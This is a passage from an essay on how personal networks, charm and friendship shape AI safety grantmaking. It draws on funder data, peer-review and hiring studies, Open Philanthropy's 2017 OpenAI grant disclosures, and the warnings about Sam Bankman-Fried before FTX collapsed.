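A professional fund should do better, since it has staff and can invite anyone to apply. But strangers can drop out at several points before the fund compares their work with other people's.

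### Finding out that there is money

Most AI safety money isn't open to general applications. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what 13 funders expected to give in 2026. Six of them were taking general applications at the start of November, and those six expected to give about $142 million of the $1.85 billion total, or roughly 8%. That figure makes the field look more closed than it is, because Coefficient Giving, which accounts for $1 billion of the total, runs open calls for particular kinds of work. Without Coefficient, the share is about a sixth.

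The other funders mostly look for projects themselves. The OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work, and the Astralis Foundation takes no unsolicited requests. Macroscopic has an email address for proposals but doesn't answer most of them. Staff who go looking for projects will naturally start with the people they know.

Mowshowitz first served as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, in a round that gave away $9.6 million. Afterwards he gave three reasons why applicants gain from associating with insiders, one of which is that insiders know the fund exists and what improves an applicant's chances. He thought it was the funders' job to tell everyone else, because if they waited for people to find them, they would end up rewarding skill at seeking money. He also thought applying was nearly always worth the trouble, even for a group he knew that expected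 a refusal and got one.

### Knowing what to ask for

Insiders also know how much to request. In 2021 the fund's evaluators drew a curve for each applicant showing the value of each additional dollar. They chose the value of the first dollar and the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the curve between those points was a straight line unless they changed it. Suppose an evaluator thinks the first dollar to either group of researchers would do 10 units of good, and she can get 5 units per dollar elsewhere. The Bangalore group says it could use at most $100,000. Its line falls to 5 at $50,000, so it gets $50,000. The other group has the same plan but also describes what it would do with $400,000. Its line falls to 5 at $200,000, so it gets four times as much.

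Mowshowitz said that evaluators could adjust for this but did not come close to doing so fully. The fund was already planning to let evaluators draw the curves more freely. But an applicant who had talked to a past grantee would have known to ask for a large amount, while a stranger might have asked for little out of politeness.

Clear published criteria would help strangers most. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, complained in 2025 that the large AI safety funders didn't have them. He had previously run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which applicants could look up how many points each result would earn. When he asked a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund about criteria, the manager said his principles were scattered across many forum comments. Regular readers of those forums will have picked up most of these principles,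 but the researchers in Bangalore wouldn't know where to look for them.

One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that applicants would game published targets, for instance by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff if funders counted meetings. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of the meetings, and could overrule the score when it seemed wrong. This is a fair answer for advocacy, but it works less well for a new research idea, which offers little to count. Coefficient publishes some broad considerations for judging applications, but one of them is the applicant's track record, which newcomers don't have.

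The application form may also put people off. Stein-Perlman, an evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, complains in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that the form is exceptionally long and stops some promising projects from applying. The fund's staff replied that a shorter form would attract more low-effort applications, which would compete with serious ones for attention. Both claims are probably right. But people without friends in the field are less able to judge whether three days of form-filling will be worth it.

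### Reaching someone who decides

Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund usually need a speculation grant before evaluators will consider them. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one, according to the fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. The figure isn't a success rate, because it leaves out applications that were never evaluated, and the fund doesn't say how many of those there were.

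Mowshowitz's second reason is that an evaluator who knows the applicants, or trusts someone who does, already has much of the information he needs. Getting that information about strangers takes a lot of time, which none of the evaluators had in 2021, so they relied heavily on impressions they already had. Some applicants received six-figure or seven-figure grants on the basis of remarkably little information.

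By 2026 the shortage of time had got worse, as the fund had about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before. Stein-Perlman says it asked evaluators to spend one hour glancing at the top of each of 150 to 200 applications and scoring them from 0 to 4, or about 20 seconds each. He thinks he read none of them in full, and says evaluators often worked from AI summaries. The fund's staff pointed out that evaluators had to form an opinion on only 50 proposals and could divide up the deeper investigations.

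Mowshowitz, who felt just as short of time in that round, wrote as thezvi that nobody could keep track of so many applications, even with extensive notes. An evaluator under that pressure learns more in 20 seconds from a familiar name than from anything else near the top of the page.

An evaluator who doesn't know the applicants may still depend on acquaintances. One of the fund's evaluators told Green-Lowe that he wasn't a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people there. The Center for AI Policy's chances with that evaluator therefore depended on whom he happened to know in Washington.

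### Getting the benefit of the doubt

Mowshowitz's third reason is that evaluators feel comfortable with insiders. In 2021 the evaluators tended to trust organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. They assumed these organisations would know the unwritten rules and avoid doing anything alarming. But a vague remark that an applicant might not be competent could badly hurt its chances.

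More than half of the money went to applicants with effective altruist branding in their titles, though the fund has no formal connection with the movement. Mowshowitz disagrees with the movement on many things, so he was more likely than most to notice this. The share doesn't prove favouritism, because those organisations may have submitted most of the good applications.

Being too close to an evaluator can also cost an applicant money. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from the decision on Lightcone Infrastructure because of a conflict of interest, and he believes Lightcone received a good deal less as a result. Applicants seem to do best when they know evaluators indirectly, through mutual friends.

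### The people who make the grants

In June 2025, Green-Lowe published a census of the staff who made AI safety grants at five institutions: Coefficient Giving, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He searched their LinkedIn profiles and official biographies for experience in philanthropy outside effective altruism.

Green-Lowe found six people on the AI safety grantmaking teams with any relevant earlier experience. One had spent ten years as a chief development officer, which mostly involves raising money. Three had worked for a few years as team leaders or front-line staff at ordinary charities, and two had briefly held less relevant jobs. None seemed to have made grants for a traditional foundation. Longview employed someone who had spent a decade running nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation, but he didn't work on AI. In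 an earlier count, Green-Lowe had found about four people with an academic style of work for every political advocate on the grantmaking teams.

He sent the five funders an advance copy a week before publishing. Several offered corrections, but he thought none of them changed his main point. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had once suggested estimating how much each project reduced the chance of catastrophe, but told him this had proved very difficult. The manager now thought grantmakers mostly had to make their best qualitative guess, and said this was basically the standard view among them.

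Green-Lowe had a strong personal stake in his argument. The funders had turned down his group, which had run out of money and stopped work by the time he published, and he concluded that they should hire more political advocates and fund more advocacy. The funders also had some knowledge of his group, since a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had worked there until February 2024 and wasn't convinced that it was getting results. That refusal may have been an appropriate use of private information.

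The census shows that the people choosing grants had similar careers, so they probably know many of the same people and find the same kinds of project easy to understand. It doesn't show that strangers with equally good projects do worse, because that would require comparing the applications.

### Whom do people think of when asked?

Economists have tested something close to this in hiring. For *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* (2018), Beaman, Keleher and Magruder recruited survey interviewers in Malawi and offered applicants a fee for referring another candidate. They told some applicants to refer a man and others to refer a woman, and let the rest choose.

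Women made up 38% of the original applicants but only 30% of the people those applicants referred when they could choose either a man or a woman. The gap came from the male applicants, since about three-quarters of the people they referred were men. The men knew qualified women, because those who were required to refer a woman found suitable ones. Offering more money for a candidate who did well didn't make men more likely to choose women, and the female applicants didn't refer enough qualified women to make up the difference.

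There seems to be no similar study of AI safety, and we can't use a gap between men and women in one labour market to estimate the gap for, say, researchers in India. But the mechanism should worry a donor who asks a friend for good projects. The friend will name whoever comes to mind, and may overlook able people he knows because they are unlike him. Better incentives may not fix this. In the Kolkata experiment, performance pay led capable men to bring more capable acquaintances, but in Malawi it left women just as likely to be overlooked.

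### What the figures show about newcomers and geography

No large private AI safety funder seems to publish figures on where its grantees live, or on how often first-time applicants or people without contacts succeed. A fund could compile these figures from its own application forms.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a government programme, offers a partial comparison. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The winners came from 8 countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, so at least 34 countries had applicants but no winners.

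Neither announcement gives the number of applications from each country. About 7.5% of all applications succeeded. If each of the 34 countries had sent one application with that chance of success, the probability that all 34 would fail was about 7%. With two each, it was less than 1%. Bad luck alone probably doesn't explain why none succeeded, but weaker applications could explain it as well as bias could.

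Some people can't get the money because of where they are based, even if everyone admires their work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can recommend grants to charities in most countries, but usually to companies only if they are in the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia. Lightcone Commons warns applicants that it is close to impossible to send grants to Russia or India, so the group in Bangalore may need legal help more than an introduction. A researcher in India asked whether the platform could instead pay for research under a contract, which he thought Indian law would allow. Habryka said that this might be a lot easier and promised to look into it.

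### When does ignoring strangers cost the donor anything?

If the two groups are equally good and the donor can fund only one, she does as much good by funding the one her friend knows as by funding the other. Her choice may still be unfair to the researchers in Bangalore, particularly if a funder invited them to spend a week on an application that nobody read properly. Her gift does less good than it could have only if the project she missed would have done more than the one she funded.

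How often that happens depends on how much money there is. Suppose there are 100 new groups, 20 of them good, and the friend knows half of each kind. With the invented rates used earlier, he endorses 6 of the 10 good groups he knows and 6 of the 40 others he knows. A donor who can pay for only 12 grants should fund those 12 groups and ignore the strangers. Half of her grants will then go to good groups, compared with a fifth if she picked strangers at random.

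Now suppose she can fund 24 groups. Only 4 of the 38 groups that the friend knows but didn't endorse are good, compared with 10 of the 50 strangers, so she should choose the other 12 from the strangers. If someone as discerning as the friend checked all 50 at $2,000 each, the checks would cost $100,000 and lead to 12 endorsements, 6 of them for good groups. Choosing 12 strangers at random would give her only 2.4 good groups on average. She would pay about $28,000 for each additional good group, which is cheap compared with the $50,000 grants.

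In 2021, Mowshowitz thought the Survival and Flourishing Fund had at least about as much money as good places to put it. Any one evaluator given the full sum would have returned a substantial part of it. By 2026, he would have gladly directed vastly more than the round had available. Donors therefore probably lost more impact per dollar by ignoring strangers in 2021, when the alternative was often to leave money unspent, than in 2026, when a stranger had to beat a known group that was itself short of money. If a lot of Anthropic's money reaches the field in 2027, the known groups may run out of useful ways to spend it, and the loss from ignoring strangers would grow again.

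### The case for sticking to people one knows

The calculation assumes that somebody can check a stranger for $2,000. Green-Lowe suggested that a medium-sized donor could hire an analyst to write criteria and run one grant round for about $50,000, which is all our donor has. He thought this could start to make sense for a budget of $100,000 if the analyst doubled the good each dollar did. But a donor with that budget would only break even, since half the money would go to the analyst. Our donor could share the cost with friends, but if she gives alone, she can hardly do better than ask people she knows.

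Some people are also unknown for good reason. If a researcher has worked in AI safety for five years and no colleague will vouch for her, a donor should wonder why, for the same reasons that make an unfunded project suspect. If only 10% of the strangers are good, 31% of those who pass the same check are good, instead of 50%. But being unknown is little evidence about the work of someone who has just moved from another subject or lives far from where the field gathers, because nobody in the field has had a chance to form an opinion of them.

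These defences are weaker for a fund that gives away tens of millions, because it can pay people to vet applicants it doesn't know and spread the cost over many grants. It has also probably funded the obvious groups already.

### Do the remedies widen the network?

Open applications are the most common remedy. Lightcone Commons asks only four questions, about the work, the use of the money, the people and the practical details, and lets applicants edit their answers later. In September 2026, Coefficient began inviting founders to propose new AI safety organisations, with funding of $200,000 or more. Both should help people hear about the money and complete the application.

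But an open form doesn't guarantee that anyone will read an application. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their own areas, and thezvi plans to do so by default. This is a sensible way to save time, but a project outside every evaluator's areas could get less attention than the 20 seconds it would have had elsewhere. Habryka personally picks some of the evaluators, and funders bring in the others. According to Manifund, their number had grown from seven to fifteen by November, and the newcomers included Scott Alexander and the head of the Transformative AI Fund, both already known in the field.

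Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that Scott Alexander's programme funded 42 of 654 applications. Alexander told the rejected applicants that he had passed over some great ideas because he and his helpers couldn't evaluate them deeply enough to feel comfortable.

The Alignment Project put more work into its open call. Its staff assessed every application on the same five points, helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent full proposals to expert reviewers. This brought in economists and physicists who may have had few friends in AI safety. However, the three projects that AISI chose to describe came from a non-profit founded by the famous AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and from professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford. The programme may have found people new to AI safety, but they were well known elsewhere. It is also closed for now, and AISI's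 *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

Changing who decides seems more promising than changing the form. For its 2026 rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to recruit separate evaluators with relevant backgrounds, partly to reach work that its earlier rounds hadn't supported. It also asked the public to suggest evaluators and networks where it might find them. This is a little like telling the men in Malawi to bring a woman, because both make people search beyond the first names they think of.

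In the main round, evaluators in the Fairness track directed $8.0 million of the $63.1 million recommended, or 13%, up from 5% in 2025. The totals don't show how much went to people the fund hadn't met before. The fund has also begun asking a panel of nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on disputed grants. The four it names include the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, both established AI safety groups.

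Manifund hopes to reach new people through regrantors with unusual networks. But only one of the 34 people on its published wish list for 2026 is listed under that heading, a student on leave from college to work at Constellation, an AI safety centre. Manifund admits that the list could use more such people. At least 19 of the 34 have already given or received Manifund money. This follows from Manifund's aim of giving more money to people who have made good choices before, because newcomers have not yet had the chance to build that record.

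Past grantees who become regrantors widen the network, but only one step at a time, and if the original grantees were all insiders, their friends will mostly be insiders too. Jesse Hoogland, whom Evan Hubinger mentored and helped fund, is now on the wish list. He will know people Hubinger doesn't, but many of them will have come through the same programmes.

Small first grants may do more for a stranger, because they pay for work that anyone can then judge. The training organisation BlueDot Impact makes quick grants to individuals and new projects, according to the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. BlueDot expected to give $11 million in 2026, Manifund $8 million and the Transformative AI Fund $4 million. The total of $23 million is just over 1% of what the 13 funders expected to give. The Long-Term Future Fund used to give about $6 million a year in grants of this kind, but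 gave only $1.2 million in 2025.

A donor with $50,000 could give five unknown groups $10,000 each. If 20% of such groups are good, she has about a two-in-three chance of funding at least one good group. But $10,000 doesn't support three researchers for long, so somebody has to read their work before the money runs out. If the next funder also starts by asking who knows them, the researchers in Bangalore will face the same problem even with a finished paper.

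## How do charm and friendship distort a judgement?

The friend who vouches for the three researchers used to share an office with their founder, and he likes her. Her charm might lead him to overrate her, because she is so articulate and confident that he credits her with abilities he has never seen her use. Their friendship might also lead him to overrate her, because he wants her to get the money and would hate to be the reason she didn't. Charm can have this effect within ten minutes of meeting someone, while friendship takes months or years to develop.

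### What people learn from a pleasant conversation

Psychologists call it the halo effect when a good impression of someone in one respect raises people's opinion of them in others. A founder who explains her idea well seems more likely to manage a budget well, even to people who have never seen her manage one. Her clear explanation is a fair sign of clear thinking, but it is little evidence that she can manage a budget.

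Suppose half of all founders are charming, and charm has nothing to do with whether their groups are good. When a founder isn't charming, the friend is as strict as before, endorsing 60% of good groups and 15% of the rest. When a founder is charming, he endorses 80% of good groups and 50% of the rest. (These rates are invented, like the earlier ones.) His vouch for a founder without charm still raises the chance that her group is good from 20% to 50%, but his vouch for a charming one raises it only to 29%. The donor hears the same praise in both cases. If she has met the charming founder, she may count her own good impression as a second vouch, even though the same charm produced both.

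Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, tested how much people learn from a conversation in which they can ask whatever they like. They had 76 Carnegie Mellon students each interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's average grade for a particular semester. Before predicting, the interviewers also received the student's earlier average and learned that it was the best statistical predictor available. Most then made a second prediction, about a student they hadn't interviewed.

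| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with actual grades | Chance of picking the better of two students |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier grades alone | 0.65 | 73% |
| Interviewers' predictions without an interview | 0.61 | 71% |
| Interviewers' predictions after an interview | 0.31 | 60% |

(The last column assumes bell curves, as with the recommendation letters.)

The interviewers did worse after talking to the student. The researchers' explanation is that irrelevant details distract people from good information they already have.

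Halfway through 26 of the interviews, the student being interviewed secretly stopped answering truthfully and began answering each yes-or-no question according to the first letters of its last two words. These interviews went much like the others. When asked whether they could infer a lot about the person, the interviewers gave an average rating of 2.85 out of 4, compared with 2.72 after truthful yes-or-no answers and 2.80 after a free conversation. In a second study, 19 of the 32 students who watched recordings in which all the answers were random thought the answers were genuine.

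People can fit almost anything into a good story about someone. Dana and colleagues describe a woman who was given the wrong time for a job interview. She arrived thinking she was early, but the panel thought she was 25 minutes late. She got the job, and one interviewer admired how composed she had been about being late.

The evidence that interviews make predictions worse is weaker than the evidence that they make people confident. The first study used five interviewees, two of them in two different semesters, so the large gap in the table depends on very few people. In the second study, watching an interview neither helped nor hurt, mainly because the predictions made without one were much worse than in the first study.

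The researchers expect interviews to do the most damage where people already have good records to go on. The three applicants have no record, so meeting the founder can't distract the donor from it, but nothing in their application will contradict a mistaken impression either. A student who had been too impressed by an interviewee could at least have looked again at the earlier grades. If the donor comes away from coffee feeling sure of the founder, it may be years before any results show that the donor was wrong.

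Organisations rarely find out how their rejected candidates would have done. The University of Texas Medical School at Houston did, because a new law in 1979 forced it to take 50 more applicants, whom it had already rejected largely because of interviews. By the end of their training and a further year of practice, these students had done about as well as those it had originally chosen.

A bad impression can spread in the same way. According to Mowshowitz, evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 round heard vague doubts about the honesty of ALLFED, a group that plans how to feed people after a nuclear war. The concrete complaint was that ALLFED had miscalculated the yearly chance of such a war and hadn't corrected the figure when someone pointed this out. After Mowshowitz published his account, ALLFED's head spent several hours on the phone with him. It turned out that ALLFED's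 head hadn't understood the fairly technical error, and he then fixed it. The fund had supported ALLFED anyway, but Mowshowitz thinks the doubts probably made a difference.

### What a tie to the committee was worth in Sweden

Friendship is harder to test than charm, because funders seldom publish their evaluators' scores. For *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (1997), Wennerås and Wold obtained the Swedish Medical Research Council's scores after a court ruled that the scores were public documents. In 1995 the council had 114 applicants for 20 postdoctoral fellowships. Committees of five reviewers scored each applicant from 0 to 4 on scientific competence, the relevance of the proposal and the quality of its methods.

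The researchers compared the competence scores of applicants with similar publication records, giving more weight to papers in journals that other scientists often cite. Applicants with a tie to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher than applicants of the same sex with an equally good record. An applicant without a tie would have needed 67 more points on the publication scale to make up the difference (margin of error 29 to 105), or roughly three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science*. The average applicant had only 40 points in total.

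The council multiplied the three scores together, so 0.22 extra points for competence would raise a typical applicant's final score by about 9%. By comparison, a letter of recommendation added 0.10 points in one of three statistical models and had no clear effect in the other two.

Men also had an advantage of about the same size over women. A woman with no tie to the committee needed 131 more publication points than a man with one, and only three of the 114 applicants had published at that level.

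The council barred reviewers from scoring applicants they had a tie with, so the extra points came from the other committee members. Wennerås and Wold conclude that these supposedly neutral reviewers raised their scores for applicants connected with a colleague. They don't show why. The reviewers may have been doing the colleague a favour, or the colleague may have told them something true about the applicant that a list of papers doesn't reveal. Applicants with ties had better publication records on average, so part of their higher scores was deserved. Only about 14 applicants had such a tie, and the study didn't follow what anyone achieved later. Li used later publications in her American study and found that close reviewers were both better informed and biased.

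Other researchers later repeated the Swedish analysis with new applications to the council, adjusting for differences between committees and scientific fields. This time women had an advantage of about 10%. Applicants with a tie to a reviewer still scored about 15% higher.

### Friends who invest together

Venture capital resembles AI safety giving in that investors often back a few people with little more than a plan, though investors can eventually see which companies succeeded. *The cost of friendship* (Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan, 2016) found that investors who share an ethnic, educational or career background are more likely to invest together, and that their joint investments are less likely to succeed. The harm is greatest in early-stage companies. The paper attributes it mainly to bad decisions the investors make after investing.

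The ties in this study are between two investors, so it applies more to funders who follow one another than to a friend who vouches for a founder. The Manifund regrantors who backed each other's choices might be slow to tell each other that a project is failing. A donor who pays for six months of research and then leaves the researchers alone makes few later decisions that friendship could distort.

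Ties between investors and founders may even help. *Alumni Networks in Venture Capital Financing* (Garfinkel, Mayer and colleagues, 2021) finds that a third of venture capital deals involve an investor and a founder from the same university. Investors are more likely to back founders from their own university and invest more in them, and these companies are more likely to go public. The paper concludes that the connections improve investors' decisions. That may be right, though a bigger investment could itself help a company go public. Many of these pairs also presumably first met when the founder asked for money, so they share a background without being friends.

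### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In at least one case, the funder of a large AI safety grant published its personal ties to the grantee. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) announced that it had recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a non-profit less than two years old. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) gives the terms as $10 million a year for three years, not restricted to a particular project. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member.

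Open Philanthropy said its main aim was to gain a role in how OpenAI approached safety and governance. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important and have far more influence than groups that only work on reducing risk. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy to ask about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this partnership.

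The page ends by disclosing the relationships. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. (The Amodeis later helped to found Anthropic.)

These ties don't show that friendship caused the grant. A funder who had never met anyone at OpenAI could have found the stated case for the grant convincing. Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with a leading laboratory, outside universities and government, that was trying to build transformative AI, and it thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It also consulted several other organisations, including safety groups and AI laboratories.

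But the ties make it hard for an outsider to know how much weight to give Open Philanthropy's judgement. It chose those two laboratories largely on the views of its technical advisers. Two of its advisers worked at OpenAI, and it didn't name the ones it relied on. It also judged that OpenAI's leaders shared its values. People who live with a laboratory's researchers are unusually well placed to judge that, but they are also less likely than most to be neutral about it. Open Philanthropy counted the existing informal relationships as an advantage because they would help the two organisations talk to each other. That was probably true, since staff are likely to tell more to a board member they already know.

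Five months later, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such ties and removed most of the earlier disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, as it stood in 2024, explains that some of the disclosures had seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Staff still had to report relevant relationships to the people who approved grants. The policy doesn't rule out grants to people whom staff know, because excluding them would mean passing over some of the best opportunities.

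This lets the people who approve a grant discount a colleague's enthusiasm, but outsiders can't tell whether they do. The Swedish reviewers would also have known about their colleagues' ties, because the council noted them on its evaluation forms, but the reviewers seem to have become more generous.

### What recusal costs

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses recusal, which means an evaluator with a personal or financial tie to an applicant steps out of the decision. Mowshowitz described how this worked in 2021. Evaluators went through the list of applicants and declared their conflicts of interest, and the group then voted on each one. An evaluator with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and couldn't direct money to it.

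Under the S-process, an applicant can lose the whole grant when a friend has to step aside. If the lone enthusiast in the earlier example had been the founder's friend, the three researchers would have received nothing instead of $50,000, unless one of her colleagues had been equally keen and paid the $50,000 in her place.

Mowshowitz points out that when one evaluator steps aside, others often make up the lost funding, though he believes they didn't fully do so for Lightcone Infrastructure. He wasn't sure he needed to step aside in that case, but he could see the sense in it. He was sure he should for another applicant, the Median Foundation. He considers the lost money an unfortunate side effect and sees no way to avoid it without making things worse.

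Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, was an evaluator in the same round. He presumably had to step aside too, which left the other evaluators to judge the organisation of someone they had just spent hours with in meetings. The neutral reviewers in Sweden were in a similar position. Recusal may therefore remove the person who knows most about an applicant but leave some goodwill among the remaining evaluators.

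In his 2025 list for donors, Mowshowitz disclosed his ties to Lightcone, including long-standing relationships with everyone involved, so readers could still use what he knows.

### What people tell a friend who has money

People also behave differently towards someone who can fund them. JamesÖz (2026) went from running non-profits to giving out grants in causes other than AI safety. In *What I didn't expect about being a funder*, he writes that within about a month, a noticeable number of people suddenly wanted to catch up with him or hear his opinion of their work. They listened more attentively, agreed with him more and laughed more at his jokes. He doesn't blame them, because he had done the same when he needed money, and he thinks people often don't realise they are doing it.

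He sees two dangers to his own judgement. If everyone agrees with him, he may start to believe that he is saying clever things. He has also become suspicious of people who may want nothing from him, including some he knew before he had the job.

Groups also rarely tell him about their problems. He hears bad news about them from other funders, friends or other non-profits, and when a group does tell him something unflattering, he is more inclined to believe its good news. For 95% of groups, he cuts the goals they send him by at least half before he considers how valuable those goals would be. A couple of people had advised one commenter, NickLaing, to make flashcards of important funders' faces so that he could spot them across a room at a large conference on global health and development.

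thezvi has helped direct the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money in four rounds, and he says this hasn't damaged the quality of what people tell him. He thinks the fund is unusually good at shutting out people who try to game it, though he worries that evaluating for Lightcone Commons might be different. He may be right about his own case, but flattery works best on people who don't notice it.

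The donor's friend at the laboratory may have a lot of money to give from spring 2027. He learned what he knows about the founder when he had no grants to offer her, so she had little reason to impress him. Anything she tells him once he is rich will be less reliable. His colleagues may also become less frank about her, especially if they know he is fond of her or hope he will fund their own projects.

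### When is a friend still the better judge?

A close friend usually knows more about the founder than a stranger does. Whether this makes his vouch more useful depends on how much his affection lowers his standards.

Suppose a detached colleague knows only a little about the founder's work, so he endorses just 50% of good groups, along with 15% of the rest. A close friend of the founder endorses 90% of good groups but also 40% of the rest, because he finds it hard to let people down. Both start from the usual assumption that 20% of groups are good.

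| Who the donor asks | Chance the group is good if he endorses it | Chance the group is good if he won't |
|---|---|---|
| Detached colleague | 45% | 13% |
| Close friend | 36% | 4% |

On these numbers, the colleague's praise is stronger evidence than the friend's, although the colleague knows much less. The friend's praise would be as strong only if he endorsed no more than 27% of the weaker groups. But the friend's refusal to endorse the group is much stronger evidence against it than the colleague's refusal. A donor may never hear a clear refusal, because it would mean letting a friend down, so she should take even a close friend's hesitation seriously.

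The friend's knowledge probably matters most when the question is about something he has seen. If the donor asks whether the founder finished her last project, and she didn't, the friend would have to lie to protect her. If the donor asks whether the founder will make a great leader, the friend can give far too generous an answer and believe it. Donors to new groups mostly need answers to the second kind of question.

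Over time, charm tends to distort a judgement less and friendship tends to distort it more. Somebody who met a founder at a conference has seen little besides her charm, while someone who worked beside her for two years also knows her faults but may be too fond of her to mention them. The best person to ask is therefore probably a former colleague who worked with her for a long time and never became a close friend. She may have few such colleagues, because people in AI safety often work, live and socialise with one another.

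Even a completely frank friend can report only what the founder let him see. This is one reason fraud can spread within groups whose members trust each other.

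## What happens when a trusted person proves unreliable?

In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and AI safety lost one of its largest donors. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had started a fund that gave to AI safety among other causes. Many people in the field trusted him because people they respected did. A jury later convicted him of fraud.

Donors usually take the risk when someone vouches for a grantee, but in this case respected people vouched for a donor and grantees were harmed. Some never received money the fund had promised them, and others had to return money they had accepted in good faith.

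### How Bankman-Fried gained his standing

Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at MIT when he met William MacAskill in 2013. MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who had co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, persuaded him to take a well-paid job in finance and give the money away. Much of what we know about the next few years comes from TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (March 2023), which draws on documents from the period and interviews with seven people, some of them anonymous.

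In autumn 2017, Bankman-Fried started a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been chief executive of the Centre. They planned to give half the profits to effective altruist causes, and a former engineer says almost everyone who joined early came for that reason. The starting capital also came from donors in the movement. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, who provides most of the money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, reportedly lent cryptocurrency worth $110 million. Sources told TIME that without such donors, the firm would have needed months to raise a similar amount, and on worse terms.

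Bankman-Fried also sat on the Centre's board until 2019, the year he started FTX. Becoming a billionaire through FTX gave him standing of his own, but he still benefited from his friends' standing. In 2022 MacAskill described himself on 80,000 Hours' podcast as "remarkably aligned with Sam". That year MacAskill also offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter and might want a partner. In text messages that later came out in a lawsuit, Musk asked, "You vouch for him?" and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" He added that Bankman-Fried was dedicated to making humanity's long-term future go well.

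MacAskill had known Bankman-Fried for nine years and could say a lot about Bankman-Fried's beliefs. But someone considering doing business with a stranger also needs to know whether the stranger keeps honest accounts, and MacAskill had heard some worrying things about that.

### What former colleagues told the movement's leaders

In April 2018, four Alameda executives asked Bankman-Fried to resign. In a planning document seen by TIME, they accused him of "gross negligence", of misreporting numbers and of failing to tell investors about poor results. They wrote that he would lie for his own gain, and that colleagues didn't trust him to meet investors alone. The former engineer says the firm didn't know how much money it had and kept no clear record of its trades. Bankman-Fried refused to resign, and the rest of the management team left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

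Around that time, Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and to Nick Beckstead, who later ran Bankman-Fried's fund. At least three people warned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019, according to emails reviewed by TIME and four people who knew of the conversations. One email said MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Others said the leaders treated the concerns as an ordinary start-up quarrel, or as one person's word against another's.

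The former engineer was waiting with Mac Aulay in an airport while she talked to MacAskill on the phone, and thought MacAskill took Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened" her. The engineer is a close friend of Mac Aulay, so this account warrants the same caution as a friend's praise. A senior member of the movement said the warnings also carried little weight because some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay over internal politics during her time at the Centre.

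MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions because an independent investigation was under way, and Karnofsky didn't respond to the questions the magazine sent him. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* had already made part of the story public shortly after the collapse. MacAskill said at the time that he had trusted Bankman-Fried and that, if he had lied and misused customers' money, Bankman-Fried had betrayed him. In podcast interviews in 2024, MacAskill said he hadn't suspected fraud.

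### Could the leaders have known?

The people who gave the warnings say they didn't foresee the fraud either. None of them had warned of a specific crime, and prosecutors date the start of the fraud to 2019, after most of them had left. Ben West, who left Alameda in 2018, makes this point in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*. People who quit before FTX existed could not have known first-hand how it later handled customers' money, and at most knew something about Bankman-Fried's character.

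Some invented rates can illustrate how much that should have counted. Suppose one founder in 1,000 will go on to commit an enormous fraud, and that 60% of those founders, but only 2% of the others, face an early revolt in which half the staff leave and the managers accuse the founder of lying. Such revolts are then 30 times as common among the future fraudsters, so a leader who hears of one should raise their estimate of the chance of an enormous fraud from 0.1% to about 3%.

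On these numbers, both sides are partly right. The leaders had no reason to expect a fraud, because 97% of founders with such a history never commit one. But 3% is a high chance of disaster when hundreds of people are about to leave jobs and sign leases because they are counting on one man's money. The warnings also mattered even if he never broke the law, since a donor who keeps poor records and misleads investors may fail grantees in more ordinary ways.

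Treating the dispute as one person's word against another's also seems wrong. The people who left had worked with Bankman-Fried every day and gave up their jobs over the dispute, so their complaints were stronger evidence than a casual remark. MacAskill could have stayed neutral about who was right and still told Musk that several former colleagues didn't trust Bankman-Fried.

### The Future Fund's regrantors

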